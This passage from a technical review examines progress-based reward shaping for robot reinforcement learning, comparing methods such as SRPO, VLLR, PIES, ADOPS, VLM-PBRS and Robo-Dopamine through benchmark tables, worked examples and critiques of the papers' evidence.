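Fei and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, using four suites of ten tasks each. They started from a model trained on one demonstration per task. The table gives success rates in per cent.

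| Suite | Before | After SRPO | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6 | 98.8 | 79 |
| Object | 54.9 | 100.0 | 59 |
| Goal | 59.6 | 99.4 | 103 |
| Long | 17.3 | 98.6 | 219 |
| Average | 48.9 | 99.2 | |

Fei and colleagues summarise this as an improvement within 200 steps, where a step is one policy update on a batch of episodes. Most of the gain does not require a progress reward, since SimpleVLA-RL, which uses GRPO with the success reward alone and the same kinds of input, averages 96.9 per cent. The difference between SimpleVLA-RL and SRPO is largest on the Long suite, where SimpleVLA-RL reaches 91.7 per cent and SRPO reaches 98.6 per cent.

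Fei and colleagues provide a better test of the progress reward in an experiment that changed only its weight. A weight of 0.8 did best, followed by 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Even at 1.0, every success ranks above every failure because the sigmoid stays below 1, so preserving that order does not by itself make a weight the best choice.

In another comparison, Fei and colleagues replaced the robot's own successes with 50 fixed expert recordings per task. The robot still learned faster at first than with GRPO and the success reward alone, but its performance levelled off and the success-only version eventually caught up. They suggest that fixed recordings become a poor standard as the robot discovers other ways to do the task. This is a concern for any progress model trained once on demonstrations and left unchanged.

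The measure of closeness also matters. When they replaced V-JEPA 2 with ImageBind, a general-purpose vision model, success levelled off at around 85 per cent. Comparing pixels made learning very slow. They also checked the scores on 700 successful and 300 failed recordings, but they chose successes that showed steady progress without dropped objects or other setbacks, so the check gives little evidence of how the score treats slips and recoveries.

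Fei and colleagues avoided step-by-step rewards in simulation because they feared that overly detailed signals could lead the policy to a suboptimal solution. On a real robot arm, they used the change in progress at each step, but only to weight actions in existing recordings. During training, a robot that learns this way cannot seek out states whose progress the model overestimates, though it can still copy recorded actions that the model scores too highly. Across five tasks, the average improvement over ordinary imitation was 66.8 per cent for one model and 86.7 per cent for another.

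### VLLR: progress only for the critic

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VLLR, a method that also combines success with a vision-language model's progress estimates, but the reward that trains the policy never includes progress. A language model first divides a household task, such as finding and picking up a mug, into subgoals. A vision-language model then estimates overall progress from pairs of successive camera images. This model sometimes detects an object that is not there, so a filter removes isolated peaks in the estimates, such as the 0.9 in the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2.

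For the first 200,000 steps, the critic alone learns from these estimates, with a reward whenever progress exceeds its previous maximum. The policy then trains for 20 or 50 million steps on 10 times the success reward plus 0.1 times a measure of its own confidence, called self-certainty. With 20 possible actions, self-certainty is

C = −(1/20) Σ log(20π(a)),

where π(a) is the probability of action a. C is 0 if all actions are equally probable and about 2.0 if one has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally.

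At that level of confidence, the agent earns about 0.2 per step regardless of progress. Without discounting, a failed episode would match a successful one's total reward if it lasted 50 steps longer. Unlike SRPO, VLLR therefore does not guarantee that every success outranks every failure, and delaying while confident poses the same risk as waiting on the rim. Yong and colleagues report that performance collapsed when self-certainty was weighted too heavily, which they attribute to excess confidence overriding the critic's estimates.

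The VLLR experiments used simulated houses from the CHORES benchmark. The main baseline, FLaRe, fine-tunes a pre-trained policy on the success reward alone. In the table, the first number is the success rate in per cent, and the number in brackets also accounts for how quickly the robot succeeded.

| Training | Fetch an object | Find an object | Find an object by its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 65.2 (54.7) | 85.0 (67.6) | 79.7 (70.6) |
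| With self-certainty | 69.2 (60.4) | 86.7 (76.6) | 89.7 (76.5) |
| With critic trained on progress | 68.0 (63.8) | 87.1 (77.5) | 89.0 (77.1) |
| Both | 70.7 (63.2) | 87.6 (77.7) | 90.1 (78.2) |

Training the critic on progress raised success by 2.1 to 9.3 percentage points and made the robots faster. Adding it to self-certainty raised success by at most 1.5 points. On three other tasks, the full method beat FLaRe by 1.1 to 7.4 points. However, FLaRe was slightly more efficient when the robot had to visit every room.

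The reason this use of progress helps is less clear than the results make it seem. The critic learns to predict the remaining progress, which is large at the start and almost 0 just before completion. The expected success reward instead rises as the task nears completion. Suppose the peg moves from progress 0.6 to 0.9 and the policy usually finishes the task. Ignoring the discount within the critic's predictions, its estimate falls from 0.4 to 0.1. When the policy starts training, this correct movement produces an error of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.30. A critic that started at the progress estimate itself would give an error of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.29.

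The critic may still help by identifying situations where the pre-trained policy tends to get stuck. But the gain alone is weak evidence of that, as Müller and Kudenko's results with wrong labels showed.

### Phasing out the progress reward

The methods so far accept that the added reward may change the optimal policy. Others use the added reward during training but aim to recover the policy that is optimal under the success reward. PIES, introduced in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, does this by learning two sets of values from the same experience. One set, Q, comes from the original reward, and the other, which we can call Q_A, comes from the added one. When the agent exploits what it has learned, it chooses the action with the highest

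Q(s, a) + ξQ_A(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, where C is a constant that the engineer chooses. Once ξ reaches 0, only the original reward affects the agent's choices. The guarantee holds if enough training remains for Q to converge.

In the peg task, an agent that has so far waited on the rim would assign waiting a progress value of 90. It would start trying only when ξ falls below p/(90 − p), the same limit as before. With C = 100 and p = 0.5, this limit is about 0.0056, but the last weight before 0 is 0.01, so the agent would exploit the progress reward by waiting throughout the phase-out. Because the values are kept separate, the agent can switch to trying as soon as the weight reaches 0 if occasional random attempts have taught it that trying is worth 0.5.

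Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on small grids and a pole-balancing task, using hand-written advice instead of learned visual rewards. PIES found the shortest path in a two-by-two grid despite harmful advice, and helpful advice sped up learning in all the tasks. However, they chose the phase-out setting C based on the quality of the advice, using 5 for harmful advice and 50 for helpful advice in the two-by-two grid. An engineer with a new progress model does not know whether its estimates will help or harm learning, so cannot choose C this way.

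### Correcting the added reward

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes an alternative, ADOPS, that keeps the added reward and corrects it only where it would reverse a choice. It uses separate critics for the success reward and the added reward F. If V and Q are the current policy's values under the success reward and V_F is its value under the added reward, ADOPS first computes

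X = V(s) − Q(s, a) + V_F(s) − γV_F(s′) − F.

X is the change in reward that would make action a exactly as good as the current policy when both rewards count. If the action is worse than the current policy under the success reward, meaning Q(s, a) < V(s), ADOPS adds min(0, X − ε) to the reward, where ε is a small positive number. Otherwise it adds max(0, X). The first rule keeps worse actions below the policy's combined value, and the second keeps the others at or above it.

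Suppose w = 0.1 and p = 0.5, and the robot currently tries to insert the peg at once, for a combined value of 0.55. Waiting one step first would be worth 0.63, but the correction lowers this to just under 0.55, so the robot keeps trying. If the robot currently waits forever, its combined value is 9. The correction raises the value of trying from 0.55 to 9, so trying only ties with waiting.

The proof therefore assumes that the learning algorithm won't settle on a policy if changing a single action would give one that is no worse by the current policy's values and strictly better once adopted. This rules out settling on a policy of waiting. The guarantee also depends on accurate critics, which are hard to obtain before the robot has succeeded a few times.

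The paper compared ADOPS with PIES and two conversion methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. The added reward was random network distillation (RND), a bonus for unfamiliar screens, so the experiment did not test a learned progress estimate. RND can draw agents into needless danger, a behaviour researchers have called "dancing with skulls".

PBIM never earned any points in the game, because the penalty it imposes at the end of an episode grew too large. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) instead subtracts each bonus after a delay of D steps. The shortest delay worked best, but both versions of GRM did significantly worse than the uncorrected bonus. A version of PIES modified to phase out the bonus itself started well, but its performance fell sharply as the bonus approached 0 and never recovered.

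All three versions of ADOPS scored higher than the uncorrected bonus on average. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for only one of them, which introduced the correction gradually while the critics improved (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method). This is modest evidence from a single game. Withdrawing a progress reward might also do less harm than withdrawing an exploration bonus if the robot already succeeds reliably by then.

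For a progress estimate, GRM with a delay of one step adds nothing new. If the added reward is Φ(s′), it pays

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)/γ = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]/γ.

This is ordinary potential-based shaping with the potential divided by γ, and the method's rule for the last step is equivalent to setting the terminal potential to 0. The method therefore cannot help GRPO learn from failures either.

### Constraining the success rate

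Another approach is to let the robot collect progress reward only as long as it still does well enough on the success reward. If J_R and J_D are a policy's expected returns under the success and progress rewards, the robot maximises J_R + wJ_D subject to J_R ≥ c, where c is the success return of a reference policy. A standard way to enforce this is to add a penalty λ(c − J_R) for violations and adjust λ during training:

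λ ← max(0, λ + η(c − J_R)),

where η is a small step size. Raising λ has the same effect as lowering the weight on progress to w/(1 + λ). With w = 0.1, p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, waiting violates the constraint, so λ rises. Once it exceeds about 17, the effective weight falls below 0.0056, and trying becomes the better choice. The engineer does not need to calculate this limit in advance.

Chen and colleagues introduced EIPO in a 2022 paper on constrained optimisation. It automatically adjusts the weight of an exploration bonus. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, EIPO raises the bonus when the agent needs to explore and lowers it when it doesn't, but it isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged and it requires additional networks and computation.

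The protection also depends on the reference policy. If that policy learns from the success reward alone and has never inserted a peg, c is 0, and waiting on the rim satisfies the constraint. If it were pre-trained on demonstrations, c would be above 0 from the start. With the model that Fei and colleagues started from, for example, λ would rise whenever the average success rate fell below 48.9 per cent.

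## Controlled experiments in simulation

The wait-or-try example shows which policy each reward makes best, but not how a neural network behaves while learning, which also depends on the critic, exploration and luck. Two simulation studies from 2026 measure this behavior by changing the reward and keeping nearly everything else the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials computed from a map and also tested a bonus that is not potential-based. Müller and Kudenko learned a potential from camera images and varied the accuracy of its training labels.

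### One opening in a line of lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a 9×9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. A line of obstacles with a single opening crosses the grid, in a new place each episode. The line is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns almost 1 if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it uses all its steps. The agent learns with PPO, has no memory, and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 section of the grid.

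Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two main potentials, both equal to −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. A third group of agents received a bonus whenever the straight-line distance shrank and no penalty when it grew. They fixed the conditions, measures and statistical tests of each experiment before running it. They trained 160 agents, ten per condition, for 3 million steps each.

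Their main measure is the area under the learning curve, which plots the success rate against training time. An agent that always succeeded would score 1, and one that always failed until halfway through training and always succeeded after that would score 0.5. The table gives the average area and, in brackets, how many of the ten runs never learned the task.

| Task and view | Success reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Bonus for increases only |
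|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) | not run |
| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.00 (10) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) | not run |

On LavaCrossing, adding the shortest-path potential beat the success reward alone with both view sizes. After correction for multiple comparisons, the result is borderline for the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer for the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference there, although the theorem also applies to it.

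The unshaped agents lacked a way to find the opening. In the five runs that Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined closely, 22 per cent of the final episodes ran out of time and fewer than 2 per cent ended in lava. In 88 per cent of the timeouts, the agent had not crossed the line.

The two potentials are more similar than their results suggest. The start and the goal are in opposite corners, so a route through the opening never has to lead away from the goal, and both potentials reward every forward step along such a route. They disagree only when the agent has gone past the opening and must go back along the line, which shortens the path but increases the straight-line distance. With the 7×7 view, 23 per cent of the straight-line agents' episodes timed out before the crossing, compared with 6 per cent for the shortest-path agents. The same problem arises for a progress estimate when a peg has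 jammed on the rim and must be lifted before it can go in.

The bonus for increases uses the same distance information as the straight-line potential, yet none of the 20 agents that received it learned either task. In almost every test episode, they went in loops. After discounting, walking directly to the goal in about 15 steps earns roughly 1.8 in success reward and bonuses, while the back-and-forth stepping described earlier earns about 2.0. The agents had therefore learned something close to the behavior this reward favors. In this experiment, leaving out the penalty for moving away hurt performance far more than choosing a poor measure of distance.

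### Deaths early in training

The straight-line potential more than doubled the share of early episodes that ended in lava. With the 7×7 view, 22.5 per cent of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended that way under the success reward alone, 28.9 per cent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 per cent with the straight-line potential. With the 5×5 view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 per cent, respectively.

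Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted that the terminal rule would cause more deaths. A step into lava raises the negative potential to 0, which gives the agent at once the reward it would otherwise collect over many steps. PPO gives extra weight to the next few steps, and an untrained critic does not account for the later rewards, so the immediate reward outweighs them.

The lump sum is about the same size for both potentials, so it cannot explain why the straight-line agents died so much more often. A likely reason is that they spent longer beside the lava. Their reward did not encourage them to go back along the line to an opening they had passed, whereas the shortest-path agents soon learned to cross.

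Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried to keep agents away from the lava by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in the cells next to it. The death rate was 56.3 per cent, no better than before. An agent loses 0.118 when it enters such a cell but gets it back when it leaves, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. The change therefore made the fatal step slightly more attractive. A penalty for lava in the task reward would not cancel in this way. A low death rate does not by itself show useful learning, however. The agents with the bonus for increases died in only 7.7 per cent of early episodes, because they kept going in circles and rarely got as far as the lava.

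### Runs that never learned

Shaping in its correct form did measurable harm only in SimpleCrossing with the 5×5 view. Every agent trained with the success reward alone learned the task. The straight-line agents all learned it too, but more slowly (p = 0.002). Of the ten shortest-path agents, seven reached success rates of 94 to 100 per cent and three never learned. These three failures could be due to chance (the comparison of areas gives p = 0.22), but they are hard to dismiss because the shortest-path potential measures the remaining distance exactly.

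Khabibullaev and Dandekar proposed an explanation for the failed runs. A negative potential gives the agent a small bonus at each step, up to 0.01 at the starting distance, which adds up over 324 steps. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in total reward before discounting, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for an episode that reached the goal. Discounting removes this advantage, but PPO does not work directly with the discounted return of whole episodes, and the training code also rescaled rewards by a running estimate of their spread.

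After seeing these results, they tested the explanation in ten further runs by adding 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which turns the bonus for lingering into a penalty. Two of the ten runs still never learned, and agents looped about as often, in 47 per cent of test episodes compared with 41 per cent before. The shift also gives the step into the goal a shaping reward of −0.92, which leaves an agent that arrives in 15 steps with only 0.04 of the success reward on that step. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten runs still succeeded in under 5 per cent of training episodes.

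The cause of the failures is unknown. It may be that the critic sees only 25 cells, which makes it too hard to predict values that depend on the agent's position on the whole map. Giving the critic the shortest-path distance as an input would test this, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not try it. They did test whether shaping helps more when the view is smaller, and found no detectable effect.

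An exact potential can also fail to help. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) used PPO in a simulated game between a broker and a trader, with the optimal value function as the potential. In five pairs of runs with the same initial weights and market data, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.00 to 8.14. It also increased the spread of per-step rewards by about 75 per cent. Five pairs are too few to rule out a real benefit, and this game gives rewards at every step, so the agent had more feedback than one that receives no reward until its first success.

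### A potential learned from image comparisons

Shortest paths are easy to compute on a grid, but the distance to an open drawer cannot be computed from a map. Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, uses a vision-language model instead. The agent first explores for 10,000 steps and stores camera images. Then, every 4,000 steps, the method draws 20 random pairs of stored images and gives each pair to the model with a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal. It then outputs 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if it detects no difference.

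A small network learns a score r for each image from these answers. It predicts that image i beats image j with probability

P = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)).

A 2-point lead, for example, means an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The potential is 0.9 × sigmoid(r), so it lies between 0 and 0.9.

The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 0 and 2 fit the answers as well as scores of 3 and 5, but the first pair gives potentials of 0.45 and 0.79 and the second gives 0.86 and 0.89. The optimal policies are the same in both cases, but the reward for moving from the worse image to the better one is about nine-tenths smaller with the second pair. The strength of the guidance therefore depends partly on the absolute level of the scores.

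Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven tasks with a simulated robot arm. Four come from Meta-World, where the arm handles a single object on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen, where other objects clutter the scene. The policy receives the positions of the robot and the objects instead of images, as a list of 18 numbers in Meta-World and 59 in Franka Kitchen. The learning algorithm is SAC (soft actor-critic), which trains from a replay buffer and rewards the policy for acting randomly. To keep costs down, Müller and Kudenko chose two fairly small vision-language models, Ovis2 with 16 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL with 8 billion.

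With the success reward alone, some runs reached the goal by chance and quickly learned the task, but many never reached it in a million steps. VLM-PBRS learned faster on average in all seven tasks, though only slightly in two. In the Meta-World tasks of pressing a button and opening a window, all of its runs were close to the optimal policy within 200,000 steps. It learned more slowly and less reliably in Franka Kitchen. On the button task, VLM-PBRS even outperformed a reward that experts had written using the exact positions of the gripper and the button.

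### The same comparisons as a direct reward

The study's most informative comparison is between two forms of reward. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced learning a score from a model's image comparisons, but used the score directly as the agent's reward. Müller and Kudenko added such a score to the success reward and compared this with VLM-PBRS, using the same vision-language models and prompts for both. They measured policies by their discounted success reward over five runs per task. The table shows the results for five tasks, ordered by how often the model's comparisons were correct.

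| Task | Correct comparisons | Score as a potential | Score paid directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 75.3% | faster than success reward alone | similar improvement |
| Turn on the top burner | 70.2% | faster | settled on worse policies |
| Flip the light switch | 60.4% | faster | settled on worse policies |
| Press the button | 59.4% | faster | settled on worse policies |
| Open the window | 54.7% | faster | similar improvement |

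On the remaining two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the comparisons were correct only 47.7 and 48.5 per cent of the time. VLM-PBRS still did slightly better than the success reward alone. Müller and Kudenko contrast this with the direct score, whose returns could fall below that baseline.

Accuracy does not predict where the direct score fails. The direct score did well on the window, where the model got 54.7 per cent of comparisons right, and badly on the burner, where it got 70.2 per cent right. The result presumably depends on which images the model gets wrong. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a gripper resting beside the button and 0 to the pressed button and everything on the way there. Resting earns 0.9 per step, and pressing earns the success reward of 1 per step afterwards. With γ = 0.99, resting is the better choice if the button is 11 or more steps away. Using the same scores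 as a potential cannot make resting the better choice.

These tasks give the success reward at every step after the goal is reached. The calculations with the weight w showed that adding a progress reward does much less harm under that rule than when success is rewarded only once. The direct score still led to worse policies on three tasks, which is good evidence for the potential-based form. The results are weaker evidence about why the direct score failed. Müller and Kudenko attribute the failures to incentives created by wrong labels, but a constantly changing reward of up to 1 per step also forces the critic to relearn large values after every update, and they report returns, not what the robots were doing.

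The comparison also does not fairly test RL-VLM-F as Wang and colleagues designed it. They used larger models, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, and a two-stage prompt in which the model first analyses the images and then picks one. Success was lower on three of four tasks when they used a single-stage prompt. They also made the robot transparent in the Meta-World images to focus the model on the object, and they did not use a success reward.

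### What the accuracy figures conceal

Müller and Kudenko measured accuracy on 100 images per task, pairing every image with every other in both orders. A model that always chooses the same position scores 49.5 per cent. Ovis2 nearly did this, choosing the second image in 81 to 94 per cent of the Meta-World comparisons.

This bias towards the second image is less harmful than it looks, because the method shows the images in random order. The bias therefore favours good and bad images equally and largely cancels out over many comparisons. The useful information comes from the few cases where the model chooses the first image. For the window task, Ovis2 did so only 639 times in 10,000, and the published counts imply that it was right in more than four-fifths of these cases. A minority of its answers were thus fairly reliable, although its overall accuracy was 54.7 per cent.

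The 20-run door-opening test replaced the vision-language model with a program of known accuracy that made a different kind of error, flipping correct answers at random. Random errors average out over many comparisons. At 20 comparisons every 4,000 steps, a full run collects about 5,000. If 60 per cent are correct and the errors are scattered, a network fitted to all the comparisons can recover much of the true order. A model that mistakes the neighbouring cabinet for the target makes the same error each time, so collecting more answers reinforces it. The finding that 60 per cent accuracy is enough to speed up learning therefore applies to scattered errors, and a vision-language model with the same accuracy may do better or worse.

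The number of comparisons per batch seems to matter little beyond a certain point. When Müller and Kudenko varied it between 5 and 40, only 5 was clearly worse.

### Whether wrong labels really help

In the same test, even agents whose labels were all wrong eventually overtook agents given only the success reward, despite a slower start. Müller and Kudenko give no statistical test for this later advantage.

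Labels that are always wrong produce a potential that ranks every pair of images in reverse, with its highest values where the gripper is far from a closed door. This should delay the first success, which is consistent with the poor start. After that, the potential matters little because the success reward is much larger. If the robot opens the door at step 100 of a 500-step episode and keeps it open, it receives a discounted success reward of about 36, while the potential can differ between two states by at most 0.9. This difference in size explains why wrong labels do no lasting damage in this task, but not why they would help. There are several possible explanations for that.

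Müller and Kudenko themselves suspect that VLM-PBRS helps partly by encouraging exploration. A potential that is 0.45 everywhere contains no information about the task, but it lowers the reward by 0.0045 at every step. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as starting with value estimates that are 0.45 too high, which encourages the agent to try untried actions. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports that adding a constant to every reward can greatly improve exploration in Q-learning. Since the potential in VLM-PBRS is always positive, some of its benefit may not depend on the images.

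Another possible explanation is the size of the replay buffer, which held the last 200,000 steps for VLM-PBRS and all 1,000,000 training steps for the success reward alone. Once an agent begins to succeed, successes make up a larger share of the smaller buffer. If the door-opening test used these default sizes, the smaller buffer gave the shaped agents an advantage or handicap unrelated to shaping. The comparison between VLM-PBRS and the direct score does not have this problem, because both used the smaller buffer.

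Luck may also have contributed. The average for the success reward alone depends on how many runs happen to find the goal, so a few more or fewer successful runs would change it considerably. Training agents with a constant potential and the same buffer size would separate these explanations, but the study did not include this control. The claim also does not hold in other settings. The straight-line potential in the grid world was far from fully wrong, yet it slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the small view.

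### Episodes that do not end at success

Müller and Kudenko's episodes all have a fixed length, 500 steps in Meta-World and 280 in Franka Kitchen, and do not end on success. Their formula sets the potential to 0 in terminal states, but these tasks have none. In their 2025 paper, they also require a potential of 0 in the last state before a time limit. When describing VLM-PBRS, they do not make clear whether the code does this or whether the critic bootstraps in that state. In any case, the effect on the ranking of policies is small, because a potential of 0.9 kept at the end of an episode adds at most 0.006 to the discounted return in Meta-World and 0.054 in Franka Kitchen.

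The fixed length matters more for the cap of 0.9, which is meant to keep the reward for the last step of a success positive. In the experiments by Müller and Kudenko, the robot keeps the potential of the goal state when it arrives and then earns another 1 at every step, so the cap was never really tested. Their experiments also had no terminal states, so they don't show how well a learned potential works when a mistaken release or a collision ends the episode, as lava does in the grid world. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested real terminal states, but with potentials computed from a map. A robot that drops a peg off the table has to deal with a terminal state and a learned potential together.

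In both studies, the simulator also detects success without error, so an error in the potential can slow learning but cannot affect the success reward. Learning is also easier because the tasks are short and the policies receive object positions or grid cells, whereas a robot would usually have to interpret camera images. Seven single-object tasks and two 9×9 grids are a narrow basis for predicting results in furniture assembly or cooking.

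VLM-PBRS learns its potential from images of the agent's own attempts and keeps adding new ones, so the potential covers the awkward poses of an untrained robot. This probably gives it an advantage over a progress estimate trained once on human video, whose training data lacks such poses. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) went further and trained an image-based reward model on simulated robot data that included random behaviour, using the simulator's own rewards to decide which image was better. The model ranked more than 80 per cent of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by between 0.06 and 0.7 of the full range.

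Accuracy fell for larger differences, although one would expect those pairs to be easier. Krack and colleagues attribute this to states that look alike but have very different rewards, and note that their model cannot identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper. The simulator can, because it has the object's coordinates, but a success detector using the same camera would have to find the slip in the image.

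## Robot learning with video-trained progress models

On a real robot, a person often has to reset the scene after each attempt, and no simulator reports whether the attempt succeeded. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys the models built for this setting. One model outputs a probability of success from a single image, and another outputs a percentage from a video. Others output a preference between two recordings or a program that computes rewards. The systems built on these models also differ in how they turn the output into a reward.

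### How Robo-Dopamine estimates progress

Tan and colleagues ran one of the most detailed robot tests of potential-based shaping with their system Robo-Dopamine, described in *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (CVPR 2026).

The 3,400 hours of training video contain more than 100,000 recordings of over 350 tasks. Real robots supply about 61 per cent of the raw samples, first-person human video 26 per cent and simulation 13 per cent. The vision-language model has two versions. Training on 128 GPUs took 8 days for the version with 3 billion parameters and 14 days for the one with 8 billion. Tan and colleagues released the full training dataset in May 2026.

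The model receives a description of the task, reference images of its start and finished states, and "before" and "after" images from a front camera and the robot's wrist cameras. It outputs the change in progress as a whole percentage between −100 and +100, relative to the distance remaining or already covered. Small forward steps dominate ordinary recordings, so Tan and colleagues sampled large gains and setbacks as often as small changes. They also included pairs of nearly identical images labelled 0 and hid some camera views or reference images at random to prepare the model for blocked cameras.

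Because the model outputs whole percentages, it cannot register very small movements. In a 500-step demonstration, each step advances the task by 0.2 per cent. Near the start, this is also about 0.2 per cent of the remaining distance, which rounds to 0. Comparing consecutive steps would register movement only after progress passes about 60 per cent, when each step covers at least half a per cent of the remaining distance. Comparing images further apart avoids the problem. Tan and colleagues found that intervals of 10, 25, 50 and 100 frames gave nearly the same progress curve for one recording.

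The average of the running total and the estimates based on the start and goal images can still be wrong in unfamiliar scenes, so Tan and colleagues describe an optional check that compares the start-based and goal-based estimates. The check weights each update by exp(−αd²), where d is the difference between the two estimates divided by their mean. With α = 20, the value in their simulation experiments, estimates of 0.72 and 0.68 give a weight of 0.94. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.0015, so the system barely changes its previous value.

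The check catches only errors that make the two estimates disagree. A peg that only appears to be in the hole resembles the goal image and differs from the start image, so both estimates would probably be high.

For a new task, Tan and colleagues fine-tune the progress model on one human demonstration. The "one-shot" adaptation they emphasise applies only to this model. On the real robots, the policy starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations.

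### What the robots learned

The reward is R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where R is the success reward and Φ is the potential. On the real robots, γ = 0.98 and R becomes 1 when the progress estimate reaches 0.95, so the same model supplies both R and Φ.

The eight real tasks include fitting a block with four holes onto four pegs, completing an electrical circuit, capping a pen, folding a towel and zipping a bag. The learning algorithm, ConRFT, first combines imitation with Q-learning on the demonstrations. Training then continues on the robot while a person corrects unsafe actions, and the corrected attempts are added to the demonstrations.

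| Training | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Rollouts | Success, 8 real tasks | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 50 demonstrations | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
| Success reward only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

The table counts the rollouts, or attempts at the task, that each method needed to reach 80 per cent of its own final success rate. In simulation, this target was almost the same for the two reinforcement learning methods, about 64 and 65 per cent, and Robo-Dopamine needed 29 per cent fewer rollouts. On the real robots, Robo-Dopamine needed 150 rollouts to reach about 76 per cent, while the baseline needed 183 to reach about 54 per cent, so the difference in learning speed is larger than the two counts alone indicate.

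By the table's definition, the robot reached about 76 per cent success after 150 rollouts, or about an hour of robot time. This conflicts with the paper's headline claim that those rollouts raise success from near zero to 95 per cent.

In simulation, shaping sped up learning but hardly changed the final success rate. Even the speedup may not come from the reward alone, because the comparison may also involve different algorithms and networks. Tan and colleagues tested two combinations of learning algorithm and policy network, PPO with OpenVLA-OFT and ReinFlow with π₀. They describe the success-only baseline as PPO, but the 81.0 in the table matches the 81 per cent that their supplementary material reports for ReinFlow with π₀.

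The simulated tasks were also not new to the progress model, because its training data include recordings from LIBERO-Goal, the benchmark named in the supplementary material.

The real-robot baseline is a closer match. The main text pairs Robo-Dopamine with the Cal-QL algorithm and names ConRFT as the baseline, but the supplementary material explains that ConRFT is a variant of Cal-QL and that the real-world experiments used ConRFT. Tan and colleagues do not report how many human corrections each policy received. Every correction adds a demonstration, so a robot whose operator steps in more often learns from better data. They also do not report whether a person or the progress threshold decided success for the baseline.

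They also tested the finished policies on three of the tasks with changed objects, layouts and backgrounds. The table gives successes out of 20 attempts.

| Condition | Block: imitation | Block: Robo-Dopamine | Circuit: imitation | Circuit: Robo-Dopamine | Pen: imitation | Pen: Robo-Dopamine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 19 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| New objects | 4 | 15 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 17 |
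| New layout | 2 | 15 | 1 | 19 | 3 | 15 |
| New background | 3 | 16 | 2 | 19 | 4 | 16 |

The policies performed well under these changes, but the comparison does not include the robots trained with the success reward alone. Human corrections and practice on the robot could account for much of the advantage over imitation, even without shaping.

The imitation scores are also inconsistent with the main results. The robot succeeded seven, five and eight times out of 20 on three of the eight tasks. Even if it failed every attempt at the other five, its average would be 12.5 per cent, but the main table gives 9.8 per cent. The two tables must come from different policies or different tests.

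In another demonstration, a person moved the target board while the robot was approaching it. The robot missed, the progress estimate dropped sharply, and the robot realigned the block and inserted it. Tan and colleagues credit the drop with guiding the recovery, but the policy chooses its actions from observations, and the reward only affects training. The demonstration is evidence that the progress model detected a setback and the policy could recover from one.

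### What the ablation isolates

Tan and colleagues ran an ablation of Robo-Dopamine on three real tasks, removing parts in turn to measure each one's contribution.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% |
| Running total only | 70.0% |
| Comparison with the start only | 65.7% |
| Comparison with the goal only | 62.5% |
| No adaptation to the new task | 63.2% |
| No potential-based shaping | 41.3% |

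The last row appears to strongly support the potential-based form. Tan and colleagues report that without it, the robot reached "good-enough" states and stopped there, as the theory predicts for other forms of progress reward.

Tan and colleagues do not specify which reward replaced the potential-based one. Their text suggests it was the difference reward, since they introduce it as the straightforward alternative, but they do not say whether they kept the success reward. In the wait-or-try task, waiting can be the better choice under the difference reward, with or without the success reward, and also under the raw progress reward, so one cannot tell from the robot's behaviour which they tested.

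If only the formula changed and the success reward stayed, the drop of 43.7 percentage points is surprisingly large. At γ = 0.98, the two formulas differ by at most 0.02 per step. A difference that small can change which action is best when the last step is risky, but not when the robot can try again after a failed attempt. If the success reward was also removed, the experiment measured the combined effect of losing the task definition and the potential-based form.

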